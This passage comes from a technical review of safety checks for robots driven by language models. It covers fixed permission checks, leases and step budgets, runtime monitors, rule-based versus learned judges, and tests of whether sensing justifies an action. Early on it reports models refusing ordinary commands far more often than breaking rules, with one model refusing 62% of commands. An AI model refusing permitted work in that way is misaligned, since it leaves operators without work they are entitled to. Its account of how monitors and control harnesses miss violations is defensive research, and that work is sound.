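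The better models refused unnecessarily more often than they broke a rule. When someone asked for a higher speed with a person between 0.5 and 1.0 m away, the correct response was to move at 30% speed. With the full history, Gemini 2.5 Flash did this in an average of 1.8 out of 17 cases per session and mostly refused to move in the others. In a later simulation, a larger local model avoided every violation by refusing 62% of commands.

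A fixed check can apply this speed rule by taking the lower of the requested speed and the limit. Bajrami and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing such hard limits outside the language model. They would leave the model to judge questions that are hard to write as a threshold, such as whether a handover presents a tool blade first.

### A fixed check outside the model

Zhan, Li and colleagues (August 2026), in *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill*, built Edge Skillguard, a fixed check for household devices such as door locks. One software agent may send another a request to unlock the front door that includes a statement that the resident is at home. The receiving agent can't tell from the message whether the statement is true. In the study, language models often approved invalid requests when they were the only check.

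Edge Skillguard ignores the claim and identifies the sender through the message system. It then compares the home's current records with a list of conditions. If any condition fails, or a value is missing or malformed, it blocks the request and records the reason. The front-door conditions are easy to adapt to the warehouse robot, though the right-hand column here is only an illustration.

| What the check compares | Front door | Drive along the aisle |
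|---|---|---|
| Issuer of the lease | The home's main agent | The site's control system |
| Holder | The agent that sent the request | The harness process in charge of the trip |
| Scope | Unlocking the front door | Driving the base in this aisle |
| Version | Matches the current records | Matches the current site map |
| Source of the reading | Phone, camera or button | Laser scanner |
| Age of the reading | Under 30 s | Under 1.7 s if nothing is moving |
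| Modes that forbid the action | Vacation or lockdown | Aisle closed |

The permitted age of an observation has to suit the machine. A sign that someone was at home 30 seconds ago may be good enough for a door, but the warehouse robot could travel 36 m in that time.

To test the check, Zhan and colleagues wrote rules for five actions involving locks, a siren and a camera. They generated 682 requests that broke at least one condition and 150 that met them all. Edge Skillguard blocked every invalid request and admitted every valid one, with a median time of about 1 ms. At 1.2 m/s, the warehouse robot moves about a millimetre in that time. The requests went to a test inbox with no device attached, so the trial did not show that a lock or a motor would respond correctly.

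In a separate test, the researchers removed the two conditions about the resident's presence and kept the four about the lease. All 24 requests with stale or missing presence data then passed. The check still blocked the 36 requests with a faulty lease and admitted all 60 valid requests. A valid lease shows that the sender has permission to ask for the action, but not that the facts the action depends on are still true.

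The perfect score on invalid requests shows that the software applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules are complete, because the researchers generated the violations from the conditions in those rules. If the rules had omitted a condition about presence, the full check would have behaved like the lease-only version and still passed a test built from its own conditions. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that the check would accept a false sensor reading in the records.

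Language models can help write these rules in advance. Zhan and colleagues had six model configurations convert written instructions into rules for the five actions. Of the 30 results, 28 passed the automatic checks at the first attempt and the other two passed after one round of feedback. The researchers then asked the models for 24 updates to the front-door rule, 12 stricter and 12 looser. The software accepted all the stricter versions and rejected all the looser ones, because loosening a rule requires the owner's approval. A person still has to make sure the original instructions cover the right hazards.

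Unlocking a door takes only a moment, so a single permission check just before the action covers most of the risk. Driving along an aisle takes longer, so the same check would have to run repeatedly until the movement ends.

### Checks that continue during a movement

*DynaHarness* (2026) describes a harness for robot arms in which every command carries a lease, a limit on joint speed and a budget of control steps. Software checks these limits 50 times a second while the command runs. A slower process monitors progress twice a second and can switch to another skill or request a new plan from the language model.

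The step budget also lets the harness reject a command before it starts. In one set of simulated tasks, the robot has 300 steps. Picking up and placing an object takes about 230, and turning a knob typically takes about 212, so the robot can't do both. A skill doesn't start if it can't finish within the remaining steps, and the harness records the reason. This check is useful for any lease, because a robot that begins to lift a box with one second of permission left may end up holding it in the air.

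On 800 new simulated starting positions, the system completed 75.2% of tasks, against 17.5% for the underlying VLA alone. In a small trial on a real arm, it succeeded in 31 of 40 runs. Most of the gain came from hand-written skills for handling objects. Removing seven of them reduced success on the development tasks from 74.0% to 16.6%. The study shows that a robot can work well with leases and budgets on every command, but it measured task success, not how much safety they add.

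A budget or lease eventually ends a failing action, but stopping it sooner requires a monitor that can recognise the failure. In one round of tests, 254 of 258 failed runs used at least 99% of their budget. Across a larger set of 5,805 runs, failed runs continued for 173 steps (nearly 9 s at 20 steps per second) after they last made progress.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (April 2026), Qin, Luan and colleagues used a simulation to test a monitor that first checks whether an action is allowed and then watches for violations while the action runs. Over 1,000 randomised trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions before they started. Several comparison methods did about as well at this stage, but none detected violations that began during an action. The monitor detected 61.3% of these. After conditions changed, the robot continued unsafely in 22.2% of cases with the monitor, down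 from 100%.

The 61.3% is largely a consequence of the simulation's settings. The researchers chose how likely the monitor was to notice a violation at each check, with an average of 60%, so the trial could not show how well a real detector would perform. It does help to show how repeated checks add up. If each check detects a violation with probability s, the chance that k checks all miss it is:

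(1 − s)ᵏ

If each check catches 60% of violations (s = 0.6), one check misses 40%, and three checks in a row all miss 6.4% if their errors are independent. But errors often repeat, since a camera that fails to detect a glass door in one frame will probably miss it in the next. A deadline still limits how long the robot can act after repeated misses, unless the harness renews the lease based on the same faulty evidence.

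The same study also shows why controlling every route to the motors isn't enough. In its logs, no command reached the robot without passing both the admission check and the policy check. Yet about 4% of unauthorised actions got through, so the checks must have approved them. Qin and colleagues prove that nothing can bypass their software. A permission system needs this property, but the proof holds whether or not each approval is correct.

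### Learned judges and fixed rules

Fixed rules suit conditions that engineers can state exactly, but they can't cover dangers that nobody wrote down. A check that a scan is less than 1.7 s old, for example, always gives the same result for the same scan age, takes almost no time to run and leaves a clear record when it fails. A persuasive message can't change the result if the check doesn't use the message as input.

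A learned judge can recognise some of those dangers. It can reject putting a phone in water without a list of every electronic device and every container of liquid. However, its answer can change with the image, the wording or the choice of model. When Zhu and colleagues used the Decisions API instead of Jev, GPT-6 Astra completed only 25 of the 36 simulated runs with a misleading note in the scene. It had completed all 36 with Jev and all 36 without LEASH. The change caused no harm, but it stopped the robot from doing some ordinary work.

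Most direct comparisons of judges and rules come from software agents. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), eight fixed rules caught every fault of four types and none of the other two types. An added rule on the required order of steps caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types. But it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the original rules had passed, perhaps because agents can reach the same result in a different order. Adding rules can therefore catch more faults but also cause new refusals.

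*AgentTrust* (2026) compared fixed rules with four learned judges on attacks that mostly depended on the meaning of an action. The rules classified 48.1% of cases correctly, and the judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. On a separate set of 630 actions that suited the rules better, the rules alone missed 6.1% of harmful actions. Adding a judge that intervened only when its confidence was high reduced this to 0.9%, and the share of harmless actions blocked did not rise above 2.1%.

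*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a study of software agents in medicine, also found that combining rules with language-model judges works better than using either alone. Rules detected 71% of deliberately inserted faults, a majority vote of language models detected 87%, and the two together detected 97%. The combination therefore missed 3%, close to the roughly 3.8% (0.29 × 0.13) expected if the misses were independent, which suggests that the rules and the judges mostly missed different faults.

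A robot's rules and judge may not be independent to that degree if both depend on the same camera image. Combining them should work better when the rules use a different source, such as a laser scanner.

It is safer to require every action to pass the fixed rules first, and then let the judge only refuse it or tighten its limits. If the judge could overrule a fixed limit, one mistaken approval would let the robot exceed it. Using both checks leads to more refusals, because either one can stop a harmless action. If the rules wrongly blocked 2% of valid actions and the judge independently blocked 5%, together they would block about 7%.

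In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a language model lists the hazards in a command and any important information it lacks. Fixed rules then use the list to authorise the command, reject it or delay it until more information is available. For example, if the model marks a missing fact as critical, the rules delay the command unless they have already rejected it on other grounds. This makes the final step predictable and easy to audit, but a hazard that the model leaves off the list can't trigger a rule.

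Blocking an action also won't fix a hazard that already exists, such as a stove that someone left on. In the simulations in *SafetyALFRED* (2026), a separate learned judge warned a household robot's planner about hazards. With these warnings, one model's success rate in dealing with misused appliances rose from 0.7% to 71.1%. Across all types of hazard, however, the same model correctly identified 57.2% of hazards and dealt with only 32.5%. A household robot therefore needs a planner that acts on warnings as well as a gate that can refuse commands.

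Both kinds of check can also fail when a measurement is wrong. Bajrami and colleagues added an error of up to 0.1 m to the distances in their tests. In 3 of the 61 violations by the three cloud models, the reported distance was within the rules but the true distance was not. A fixed rule using the same reading would have allowed those movements too, unless engineers had added a margin for the error.

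## Perception sufficiency: when sensing justifies an action

Perception is sufficient for an action if the action would meet its constraints in every state of the world that the evidence leaves plausible. This test applies whether a distance reading is slightly wrong, the robot's view is partly blocked, or its latest image is two seconds old. Adding a margin to the distance reading helps in the first case but does little in the other two.

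### The worst plausible state

Let U be the set of states that remain plausible given everything the robot has sensed. For each constraint k, engineers write a number cₖ(a, s) that is positive if action a would break the constraint in state s, and zero or negative if it would not. Or gives a conservative test based on the worst violation anywhere in the set:

q(a) = max cₖ(a, s), taken over all states s in U and all constraints k

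The evidence justifies the action if q(a) ≤ 0. If the robot knew the state exactly, U would contain a single state and the test would be an ordinary constraint check. As data get older or something blocks the view, U grows, and q(a) can rise but never fall.

Suppose a stack of cartons at the side of the aisle hides everything more than 0.8 m ahead of the warehouse robot. The aisle may be empty for another 3 m, or a trolley may be just out of view, so U contains both possibilities. The constraint is that the stopping distance d must not exceed the clear distance D, so c = d − D. The worst plausible state has D = 0.8 m.

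Driving at 1.2 m/s requires 0.95 m, so q is 0.15 m and the evidence does not justify the action. At 0.6 m/s the robot requires 0.15 + 0.11 + 0.20 = 0.46 m, so q is −0.34 m and the action is justified. The highest justified speed is about 1.04 m/s if nothing else moves. The harness can therefore offer the planner a slower drive instead of refusing the action.

### Choosing the set or the risk limit

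When engineers choose U, they treat every state outside it as impossible. The 1.04 m/s limit, for example, holds only if whatever is behind the cartons stands still. If U also includes a person about to walk out towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the clear distance must also cover how far the person walks while the robot stops, and the highest justified speed falls to about 0.15 m/s. The site's operators have to decide whether people can be in that aisle before they can judge whether the robot's sensing is good enough.

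Engineers often build U from statistical error ranges, which can make it smaller than they intend. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that combining 95% ranges for 13 quantities does not produce a 95% set. If the errors are independent, all 13 quantities fall within their ranges only 51% of the time. Errors can also change during a long movement, so *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks a controller against the worst sequence of perception errors and disturbances up to a fixed time.

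The alternative is to accept a small chance of a violation. The evidence then justifies an action if:

P(cₖ(a, s) > 0 for some k, given the evidence) ≤ r

Here r is the risk limit. Suppose site records show that something stands just beyond the cartons on 1 drive in 1,000. With r = 0.1%, the robot may drive at 1.2 m/s, which the worst-case test forbids. At 200 such drives a day, this limit allows about one violation every five days. The violation here is mild, because the robot would stop 5 cm from the obstacle instead of the intended 20 cm, but the formula counts it the same as a collision.

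The probability also needs evidence. Supporting a limit of 0.1% would take about 3,000 drives without a violation, by the same calculation as for test runs. Even then, the risk at the shift change, when people fill the aisles, could be much higher than the average over the whole day.

A limit on each action does not limit the total risk when a planner can keep trying, as the calculation for LEASH's gates showed. To fix this, Wan and colleagues suggest working out the whole set of justified actions from U before looking at any proposal. In the aisle, that set is every speed up to 1.04 m/s. If the true state is in U, every action in the set is safe, so extra attempts add no risk.

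They also prove that, when a fixed calculation produces the set and the planner has no other route to the motors, the chance of a violation during a run is at most:

Γ + η

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside U, and η is the risk left over from the design, such as a flaw in the argument that the fallback is safe. Neither term depends on the planner, so the bound still holds when the planner changes, as with Simplex. But the bound is valid only if the estimate of Γ holds for whatever behaviour a new planner produces.

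### Accurate, healthy and confident sensing

A depth image can be accurate to the centimetre and still be too old to justify an action. Suppose a robot is standing still and its latest image, taken 1.5 s ago, shows 3.0 m of clear aisle. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s could have come 2.4 m closer since then, leaving as little as 0.6 m clear, so the image no longer justifies driving at 1.2 m/s.

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) describes the same problem in software. An AI agent checks a draft passport application and records that it is ready. The applicant then edits a required field. The recorded check is still true of the old draft but does not justify submitting the new one. Robots that remember where objects are have a similar weakness, which *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) calls "stale grounding". Such a robot has to look again when the remembered location no longer supports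 the action.

A robot may lack the evidence it needs even when its sensors are working properly. At a blind corner at the end of a rack, a laser scanner may pass its self-test and return only correct distances, but it can't measure what is around the corner. Its readings might justify approaching the corner slowly but not turning it at full speed.

High confidence in a detection does not by itself justify acting on it. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, give the example of a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. A car that slowed down for it could be hit from behind, because other drivers would not expect it to brake. A reported confidence of 99% would not have made braking any safer.

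A robot doesn't need complete information about its surroundings. If a warehouse robot can't identify an object on a shelf beside the aisle, it can still drive past, provided its sensors show that the object is outside its path. The object's identity matters only if the task is to fetch it. Molloy and McDermid describe an image from a level crossing in which a detector missed several pedestrians, one partly hidden behind another and two partly hidden by trees. They suggest that the vehicle's behaviour might still have been safe, because the detector had found the person most at risk.

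### Silent failure

Or, who heads the company STATE16, gives silent failure a formal definition in his 2026 review. A silent failure occurs when the system authorises an action and at least one of two things is true: the action would not be authorised if the true state were known, or the evidence was insufficient. This definition covers three of the four possible outcomes of an authorisation:

| | Action acceptable in the true state | Action unacceptable in the true state |
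|---|---|---|
| Evidence sufficient | Justified and safe | Silent failure |
| Evidence insufficient | Silent failure, without harm | Silent failure |

In the bottom left cell, the robot drives past the cartons at 1.2 m/s, and the drive counts as a failure even though the aisle happens to be empty. A site can find and count such drives in its logs before anyone is hurt. However, if the test for sufficiency is too strict, a robot's record can look alarming.

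Or's paper leaves that test open and treats the question of how to tell whether a robot's picture of the world is reliable enough for a specific action as unsolved. The worst-case test is one possible answer. Under this test, if the constraints are complete, a case can fall in the top right cell only when the true state was outside U. An investigator would then look for a mistake in how engineers built U, such as failing to account for an obstacle type that the scanner can't detect.

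Checks elsewhere in the system can easily miss such failures. In Or's example of an outdated map, a filter for harmful instructions allows "move to the target pallet" because the request is harmless, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as valid. Only a check on the state estimate would stop the robot.

### Sensing only what the action requires

*Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* (2016) sets out the "knowledge of preconditions" principle, which says that if a fact is necessary for an action, then knowing that fact is necessary too. A machine "knows" a fact if it holds in every situation the machine can't distinguish from the present one, which matches the worst-case test. For example, a cash machine that must pay only customers with good credit has to know that a customer's credit is good. If it did not know, some customer with bad credit would look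 the same to it, and it would pay that customer too. The principle applies to any machine whose internal state completely determines whether it acts.

Erdmann, a roboticist, started from the action in designing sensors. As McFassel and Shell explain in *Every Action-Based Sensor* (2020), he argued that a sensor should tell a robot what to do next and need not identify the state it is in. His method has four steps:

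1. Find a plan that achieves the goal.
2. Give each state a number that falls as the plan approaches completion.
3. For each action, mark the region of states where the action reduces that number.
4. Design a sensor that reports, for the current state, one or more actions that make progress.

If a warehouse robot only has to move along a straight aisle and wait behind anything in its way, its sensor needs to distinguish just two cases, "drive" and "wait". It doesn't need to report whether the obstacle is a trolley or a pallet.

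McFassel and Shell found that the method overlooks some sensors because Erdmann worked backwards from the goal, which yields only the fastest plan. For some other plans, the second step is impossible. For example, a robot might choose at random between two winding routes and then keep to its choice. One route visits place d before place e, and the other visits e before d, so the number would have to be higher at d than at e for one route and lower for the other. McFassel and Shell call this a crossover and prove that a suitable number exists exactly when a plan has no crossovers.

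Splitting a plan with crossovers into several plans without them, and deriving sensors from each, repairs the method. This produces a set of possible sensors, with no single best one for the task. The information a robot needs therefore depends on its plan as well as its goal, so a designer may be able to use a cheaper sensor if the robot takes a different route.

Erdmann's theory concerns progress towards a goal and perception sufficiency concerns safety constraints, but both require sensors to distinguish situations that call for different actions. Alglave and Cousot prove a similar result for permission checks, which can accept every acceptable case and nothing else only if no acceptable case looks identical to an unacceptable one. They also show that choosing a small enough group of information sources is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But ten candidate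 sensors give only 1,024 combinations, so a computer can try them all.

*Observation Design for Certified Control Authority* (2026) applies this principle by directing sensing effort at the constraints that currently limit the robot. When the cartons limit the warehouse robot's speed, measuring the gap beside its wheels more precisely would not let it go faster.

### The value of another look

Decision theory offers a way to work out whether more sensing is worthwhile. The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from choosing an action after an observation instead of before it. *When to Make a Decision* proposes a framework for comparing ways of gathering information by their cost, their risk, and how much they are expected to reduce uncertainty relevant to the task. Its designers have not yet tested the framework.

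Suppose racking hides a 6 m stretch of aisle. The robot can cross it at 0.6 m/s in 10 s, or at 1.2 m/s in 5 s if it first confirms that the stretch is clear. Looking takes 2 s. If p is the chance of finding it clear, the expected time with a look is:

2 + 5p + 10(1 − p) = 12 − 5p seconds

At p = 0.8 this comes to 8 s, which saves 2 s. If p is below 0.4, looking takes more time than it saves, so the robot should cross slowly without looking.

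A robot can use the value of information to choose between safe options, but should not use it to accept an unjustified action. Even if looking took 20 s, the robot would have no grounds for crossing at 1.2 m/s. In *When to Make a Decision*, the robot carries out its task once its confidence exceeds a threshold. This makes sense for finding mugs, but for a collision the threshold would have to be the risk limit r, applied to the action itself.

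### From hazards to sensing requirements

Engineers can also derive a robot's sensing requirements from its intended actions before building it. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) starts with the situations a vehicle may meet and the crashes that misperception could cause. This analysis determines which facts the vehicle must perceive, at what range, how quickly and with how much uncertainty. For pedestrians, these facts may include position, movement and activity.

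The warehouse robot's required detection range depends on its stopping distance. At 1.2 m/s it must detect a stationary obstacle from at least 0.95 m away, plus any measurement error. A person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.6 m while the robot stops, so it must detect people from 2.55 m. At 0.5 m/s, 1.3 m is enough. A site could therefore buy a better sensor or run the robot more slowly.

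Molloy and McDermid adapt a method from the chemical industry to find how perception can fail. Chemical engineers take each flow in a plant and ask what would happen if there were more of it, less of it or none. Molloy and McDermid apply guidewords like these to a perception system's output, and add "intermittent" for objects that appear in some images but not others. The table applies five of their guidewords to the warehouse robot, and its requirements are only illustrative.

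| Guideword | Error in the aisle | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| No | The scanner misses a trolley | Another type of sensor covers the same area |
| As well as | A reflection appears as an obstacle, and hard braking throws off a carton | Limit braking force when loaded, and lower the speed to match |
| Reverse | An approaching person appears to be walking away | Compare the direction with successive distance readings |
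| Late | The robot detects a trolley only 0.7 m away | Detection from at least 0.95 m at 1.2 m/s |
| Intermittent | The trolley disappears from some scans | Keep it on the map until several scans show the space empty |

In the fatal collision in Tempe, the system's classifications kept changing, which was an intermittent error, and it recognized the pedestrian only 1.2 s before impact, which was a late error. Molloy and McDermid stress that many errors are harmless and that analysts need to know how the rest of the system will respond. They demonstrate the method on driver assistance functions. Its value for robots depends on whether analysts think of the right errors.

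Engineers need frequencies to turn such a list into a safety claim. For each dangerous situation, *The missing link* (2021) multiplies how often the situation occurs, how often the perception component misperceives it, and how often that misperception causes a crash. If the warehouse robot meets a trolley on 1 trip in 100, fails to detect it 1 time in 1,000, and hits it in half of those cases, it will average 5 collisions per million trips. At 200 trips a day, that is about one every 1,000 days. The calculation covers only the listed misperceptions, so the argument also needs a separate claim that the list includes every dangerous one.

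Simulation can estimate how good perception must be when these relations are too complex to calculate by hand. *Efficient Determination of Safety Requirements for Perception Systems* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulator of the complete system to find which levels of perception performance keep it safe, with aircraft collision avoidance as the example. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (2022) accounts for the effect of errors on safety during training, so that a dangerous error counts more than a harmless one of the same size. This made a simulated aircraft avoidance system 37% safer than a baseline, though the method does not guarantee safety.

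### The regress objection

The worst-case test depends on U, and the robot works out U partly from its own sensors. If a dirty lens makes the aisle look clear, it may also make the estimated error look small. The robot would need further evidence that its error estimate is right, then evidence for that evidence, and so on. Molloy and McDermid describe the practical form of this problem, in which the decision-making part of the system has to treat the model of the world as true because it has nothing else to check the model against.

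A theorem by Wan and colleagues shows how severe the problem can be. Take two states, one where an action is safe and one where it is not. Let β be the chance that the check refuses the action in the safe state, and α the chance that the check makes an unsafe approval in the other. Let δ measure how well the robot's readings distinguish the two states, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. Then:

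α + β + δ ≥ 1

Suppose a closed glass door and an open doorway produce identical readings, so δ = 0. A check that lets the robot through the open doorway 90% of the time will also approve driving into the closed door 90% of the time. If the readings differ slightly and δ is 0.2, it will still approve driving into the closed door at least 70% of the time. A better model can't get below this limit, because the readings don't contain enough information to distinguish the two cases more reliably.

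One reply is to add a simpler, independent sensor, such as an ultrasonic sensor, which can detect the glass and whose failures engineers can measure in advance. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly recommends that a system with a learned sensor keep machine learning out of the "guards" that check whether the system is leaving its permitted region, because learned guards may be impossible to verify and the guards need more assurance than the sensor.

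Using several sensors helps only if they fail in different situations. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) calls for a rigorous argument that no situation within the operational design domain (ODD) makes all of them fail. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss 1 obstacle in 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same obstacle 1 time in 10,000. But if 1 obstacle in 500 is a sheet of glass that neither can detect, both will miss at least 1 in 500, or 20 times as many.

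Another reply is to treat everything the robot hasn't seen as occupied. At the blind corner, the robot then only has to determine where its view ends, which is much easier than determining what is beyond it. This is a good default for cartons and racks. It fails for the glass door, because the laser passes through the glass and the robot records the space behind it as seen. It can also make the robot very slow, as with the 0.15 m/s limit for a hidden person.

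The robot can also choose an action that needs less knowledge. At 0.6 m/s it doesn't have to find out whether there is a trolley behind the cartons, because it can stop either way. Alglave and Cousot similarly define a sound check as one that accepts an observation only when every possible world that matches it passes. However, there may be no action that suits every plausible state. A gripper holding an unknown bag might need a firm grip if the bag is heavy and a gentle one if it contains eggs. In such cases, Wan and colleagues require the system to switch to its fallback, and engineers must have established separately that the fallback is safe.

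Engineers can avoid some of these dilemmas by changing the robot's surroundings. If a site removes its glass doors or puts opaque strips on them at the scanner's height, the robot no longer has to distinguish an open doorway from a closed glass door. A site can also close an aisle to people while robots use it.

A robot can't establish the quality of its sensing from that sensing alone, but engineers can keep the chain of checks from being endless. Before the robot starts work, they can test how each sensor fails and set rules about what may be in the building. Perception is then sufficient on the assumption that the test results still apply and the rules are followed, and the operating envelope should include those assumptions. If it doesn't, a contractor could install an unmarked glass door and the robot would drive towards it with every check passing.

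## Evidence at run time that sensing can be trusted

Engineers can test a scanner before the robot starts work, but its window may get dirty an hour later. The robot needs evidence during operation that its measurements are still good enough to justify an action. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) surveys monitors that could supply this evidence when a neural network interprets the sensor data. Traditional safety monitors often rely on the estimated state of the world without checking it. The survey covers many ways to check that estimate, but Ferreira and colleagues consider the published results too contradictory to show which work best.

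### Data age and sensor health

The simplest check rejects a reading whose timestamp is too old, as Edge Skillguard does before unlocking a door. This catches a stalled scanner or a queue of delayed images, provided the timestamp records when the measurement was taken, not when it arrived. However, a frozen camera may keep sending the same picture with new timestamps. Engineers can detect this by comparing successive images, because noise makes two real images differ slightly even when nothing moves.

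Self-tests check the sensor itself. A laser scanner, for example, might check that its mirror is turning at the right speed and that its window is clean. Ferreira and colleagues describe software that learns the normal noise and lighting of a camera's images and flags images that differ. Engineers have used this approach to find water droplets in images for automated driving. Another method compares camera images with motion-sensor data to detect errors in the camera's calibration.

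These tests are good at finding defects and changes in light or weather, but they don't check whether the network interprets the image correctly. For example, a working camera can send a sharp image of a forklift to a detector that has not learned to recognise forklifts.

### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor can reveal some of those mistakes. One monitor in the survey compares the shapes that a network finds in a camera image with points from a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Another compares the objects found by two cameras, to catch any that one of them missed. Such cross-checks are suited to checking position and size, but they are little help in deciding whether a box is on the approved list, because a few distance points look much the same for approved and unapproved boxes.

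Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, built a cross-check for a model car at one-eighth scale. The car has a stereo camera and a lidar camera, each with its own object detector. Both detectors list the class, size, distance and measurement time of every object they find. The monitor then compares the lists:

1. It calculates the region around the car that matters for safety, using the car's speed, steering and braking.
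2. It ignores objects outside that region.
3. It removes objects older than a time limit, and reports an inconsistency if the other list never contained a match for them.
4. It checks that each remaining object has a counterpart of similar class, size and distance.

The limits for "similar" are hard to choose because the sensors run at different rates. If the warehouse robot and a person approach each other at a combined 2.8 m/s, and one image is 0.1 s older than the other, two correct distance measurements will differ by 28 cm. A limit that allows for this will also let through real errors of up to 28 cm.

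Aslam and colleagues tested the monitor in three scenes, with the car and all the objects standing still. In one, only the lidar camera detected a wooden dummy outside the safety region, and the monitor correctly ignored it. In another, the dummy was inside the region, again detected only by the lidar camera, and the monitor reported an inconsistency. In the third, both detectors found a traffic light and the monitor reported agreement.

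This small trial shows that the logic runs on real sensors and responds when one detector misses an object. It can't provide an error rate, because the researchers arranged each scene to produce a known result. Even if the scenes had been a random sample, three correct answers out of three would show with 95% confidence only that the monitor is right more than 37% of the time. The researchers left moving objects and the car's reaction to a warning for later work.

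The three scenes also left out the most dangerous case, in which neither detector recognises a dummy in the car's path. The monitor would then show a green light, because it counts two empty lists as agreement. Both detectors could easily miss the dummy together, because they use the same type of neural network, YOLO Nano. The distances in both lists also come from the lidar camera, so agreement about distance is not independent evidence.

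### Plausibility over time

Physical limits on movement provide another check. If the warehouse robot measures the distance to a person ten times a second, that distance can shrink by at most about 28 cm between readings at the speeds assumed here. If it drops from 3.0 m to 1.5 m between two readings, a reading is wrong or the robot has confused two objects. Ferreira and colleagues describe monitors that flag objects which flicker in and out of successive images, or whose size is wrong for their location. On a production line, where parts move in a regular rhythm, a monitor can also predict where each part should be.

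None of these monitors would catch a steady error. If the detector misses a trolley in every image, its output consistently shows an empty aisle.

A VLA makes such checks harder because it may never produce a list of objects. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) looks for warning signs in the movements instead. At each step, the VLA π0 plans 50 movements, carries out the first five, then makes a new plan from a new image. The next five movements of the old plan should resemble the first five of the new one. A large difference suggests the model is no longer following a consistent plan. Very small movements may mean the arm is stuck, and very large ones may mean it is moving erratically.

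These signs are ambiguous, since an arm waiting for a person also hardly moves, and an arm reaching for the wrong carton may move smoothly. Ma and colleagues therefore use them only as rough labels to start training a detector that reads the VLA's internal activity. People then label the runs for which the detector's output is most uncertain, and the researchers train it further on those.

### Inputs unlike the training data

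Other monitors check whether the robot is seeing something new. One common type is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on normal warehouse images rebuilds those well, so a large difference between an image and its rebuilt version marks the image as unusual. Some monitors instead record the patterns of activity inside the detector during training and then check for patterns that aren't in that record.

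An input can be unfamiliar in several ways, which call for different responses. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a detector that has no category for dogs. Cleaning up the image would not help, because the detector has no correct label to give. Fog degrades the image but leaves the categories valid, so removing haze or using a backup sensor may help. A detector trained in summer may fail to recognise people in winter clothes, and a clearer image would not fix that. Someone may also alter a scene deliberately, for example by painting black lines that a network mistakes for a road lane.

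But a network may classify an unfamiliar image correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. The best image classifier in the survey mislabelled about 9% of test images that came from the same source as its training data. Ferreira and colleagues therefore argue for judging a monitor by whether it detects wrong outputs. By that standard, most detectors of unfamiliar inputs in an earlier benchmark produced many false alarms and missed many errors.

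An autoencoder and a detector trained on the same images may learn different features, so the autoencoder can reconstruct an image well even when the detector performs poorly on it. Monitoring the detector's own internal activity avoids this problem, but the best layer to monitor varies between data sets.

### Uncertainty estimates

A network can also estimate how reliable its own answer is. Image classifiers' raw confidence scores are often too high, as are those of some VLAs, so researchers have looked for better measures. Monte Carlo dropout runs the network several times on the same image, switching off a different random set of artificial neurons each time. Distance estimates of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 m are stable, but if they are 1.2, 3.0 and 4.5 m, the robot shouldn't rely on any of them. An ensemble works similarly but compares the outputs of several separately trained networks.

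Twenty runs of 10 ms each would add 0.2 s to the robot's reaction time. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that current methods are either too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems, though they expect this could change soon. Agreement between the runs is also weak evidence if the training data contained no glass doors, because every version of the network may make the same mistake.

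### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a safety margin. It doesn't require the network's confidence to be accurate, or the errors to follow any particular distribution. Suppose the warehouse robot estimates distances with a camera, and its engineers want a margin that is large enough 95% of the time:

1. On 199 separate trips, they measure the true distance to an obstacle and subtract it from the camera's estimate. A positive error means that the obstacle was closer than the camera indicated.
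2. They sort the 199 errors from smallest to largest.
3. They add one to the number of errors and multiply by the desired coverage: 200 × 0.95 = 190.
4. They take the 190th smallest error as the margin.
5. During operation, the robot subtracts this margin from every new estimate.

If the 190th smallest error is 0.12 m and the camera indicates 1.00 m of clear aisle, the robot relies on only 0.88 m. Its highest justified speed is then about 1.13 m/s, so 1.2 m/s is slightly too fast.

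To see why the method works, we can rank the 199 old errors and the new one from smallest to largest. If the new case resembles the old ones, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 200. It stays within the margin if its rank is 190 or lower, and the chance of that is 190/200, or 95%.

This argument assumes that the 200 cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Using 199 successive images from one drive would violate this assumption, because their errors would be nearly identical and the errors on another drive could be very different. A scratched lens or new lighting would also violate it.

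Coverage also holds only on average. Suppose 90% of the obstacles are plain cartons, for which the margin is large enough 98% of the time, and 10% are pallets in shiny wrapping, for which it is large enough only 68% of the time. The average is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%, as promised. But in an aisle full of wrapped pallets, nearly one estimate in three would be off by more than the margin. The engineers could calculate a separate margin for wrapped pallets if the robot can recognise the wrapping.

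The 95% is also an average over possible sets of past errors. The margin from one set of 199 errors might be large enough 93% of the time in the long run, and the margin from another 97%. Higher coverage needs more data. Using the largest of 199 errors as the margin gives 99.5% coverage, while a one-in-a-million miss rate would require at least 999,999 past errors.

### Conformal alarms for VLAs

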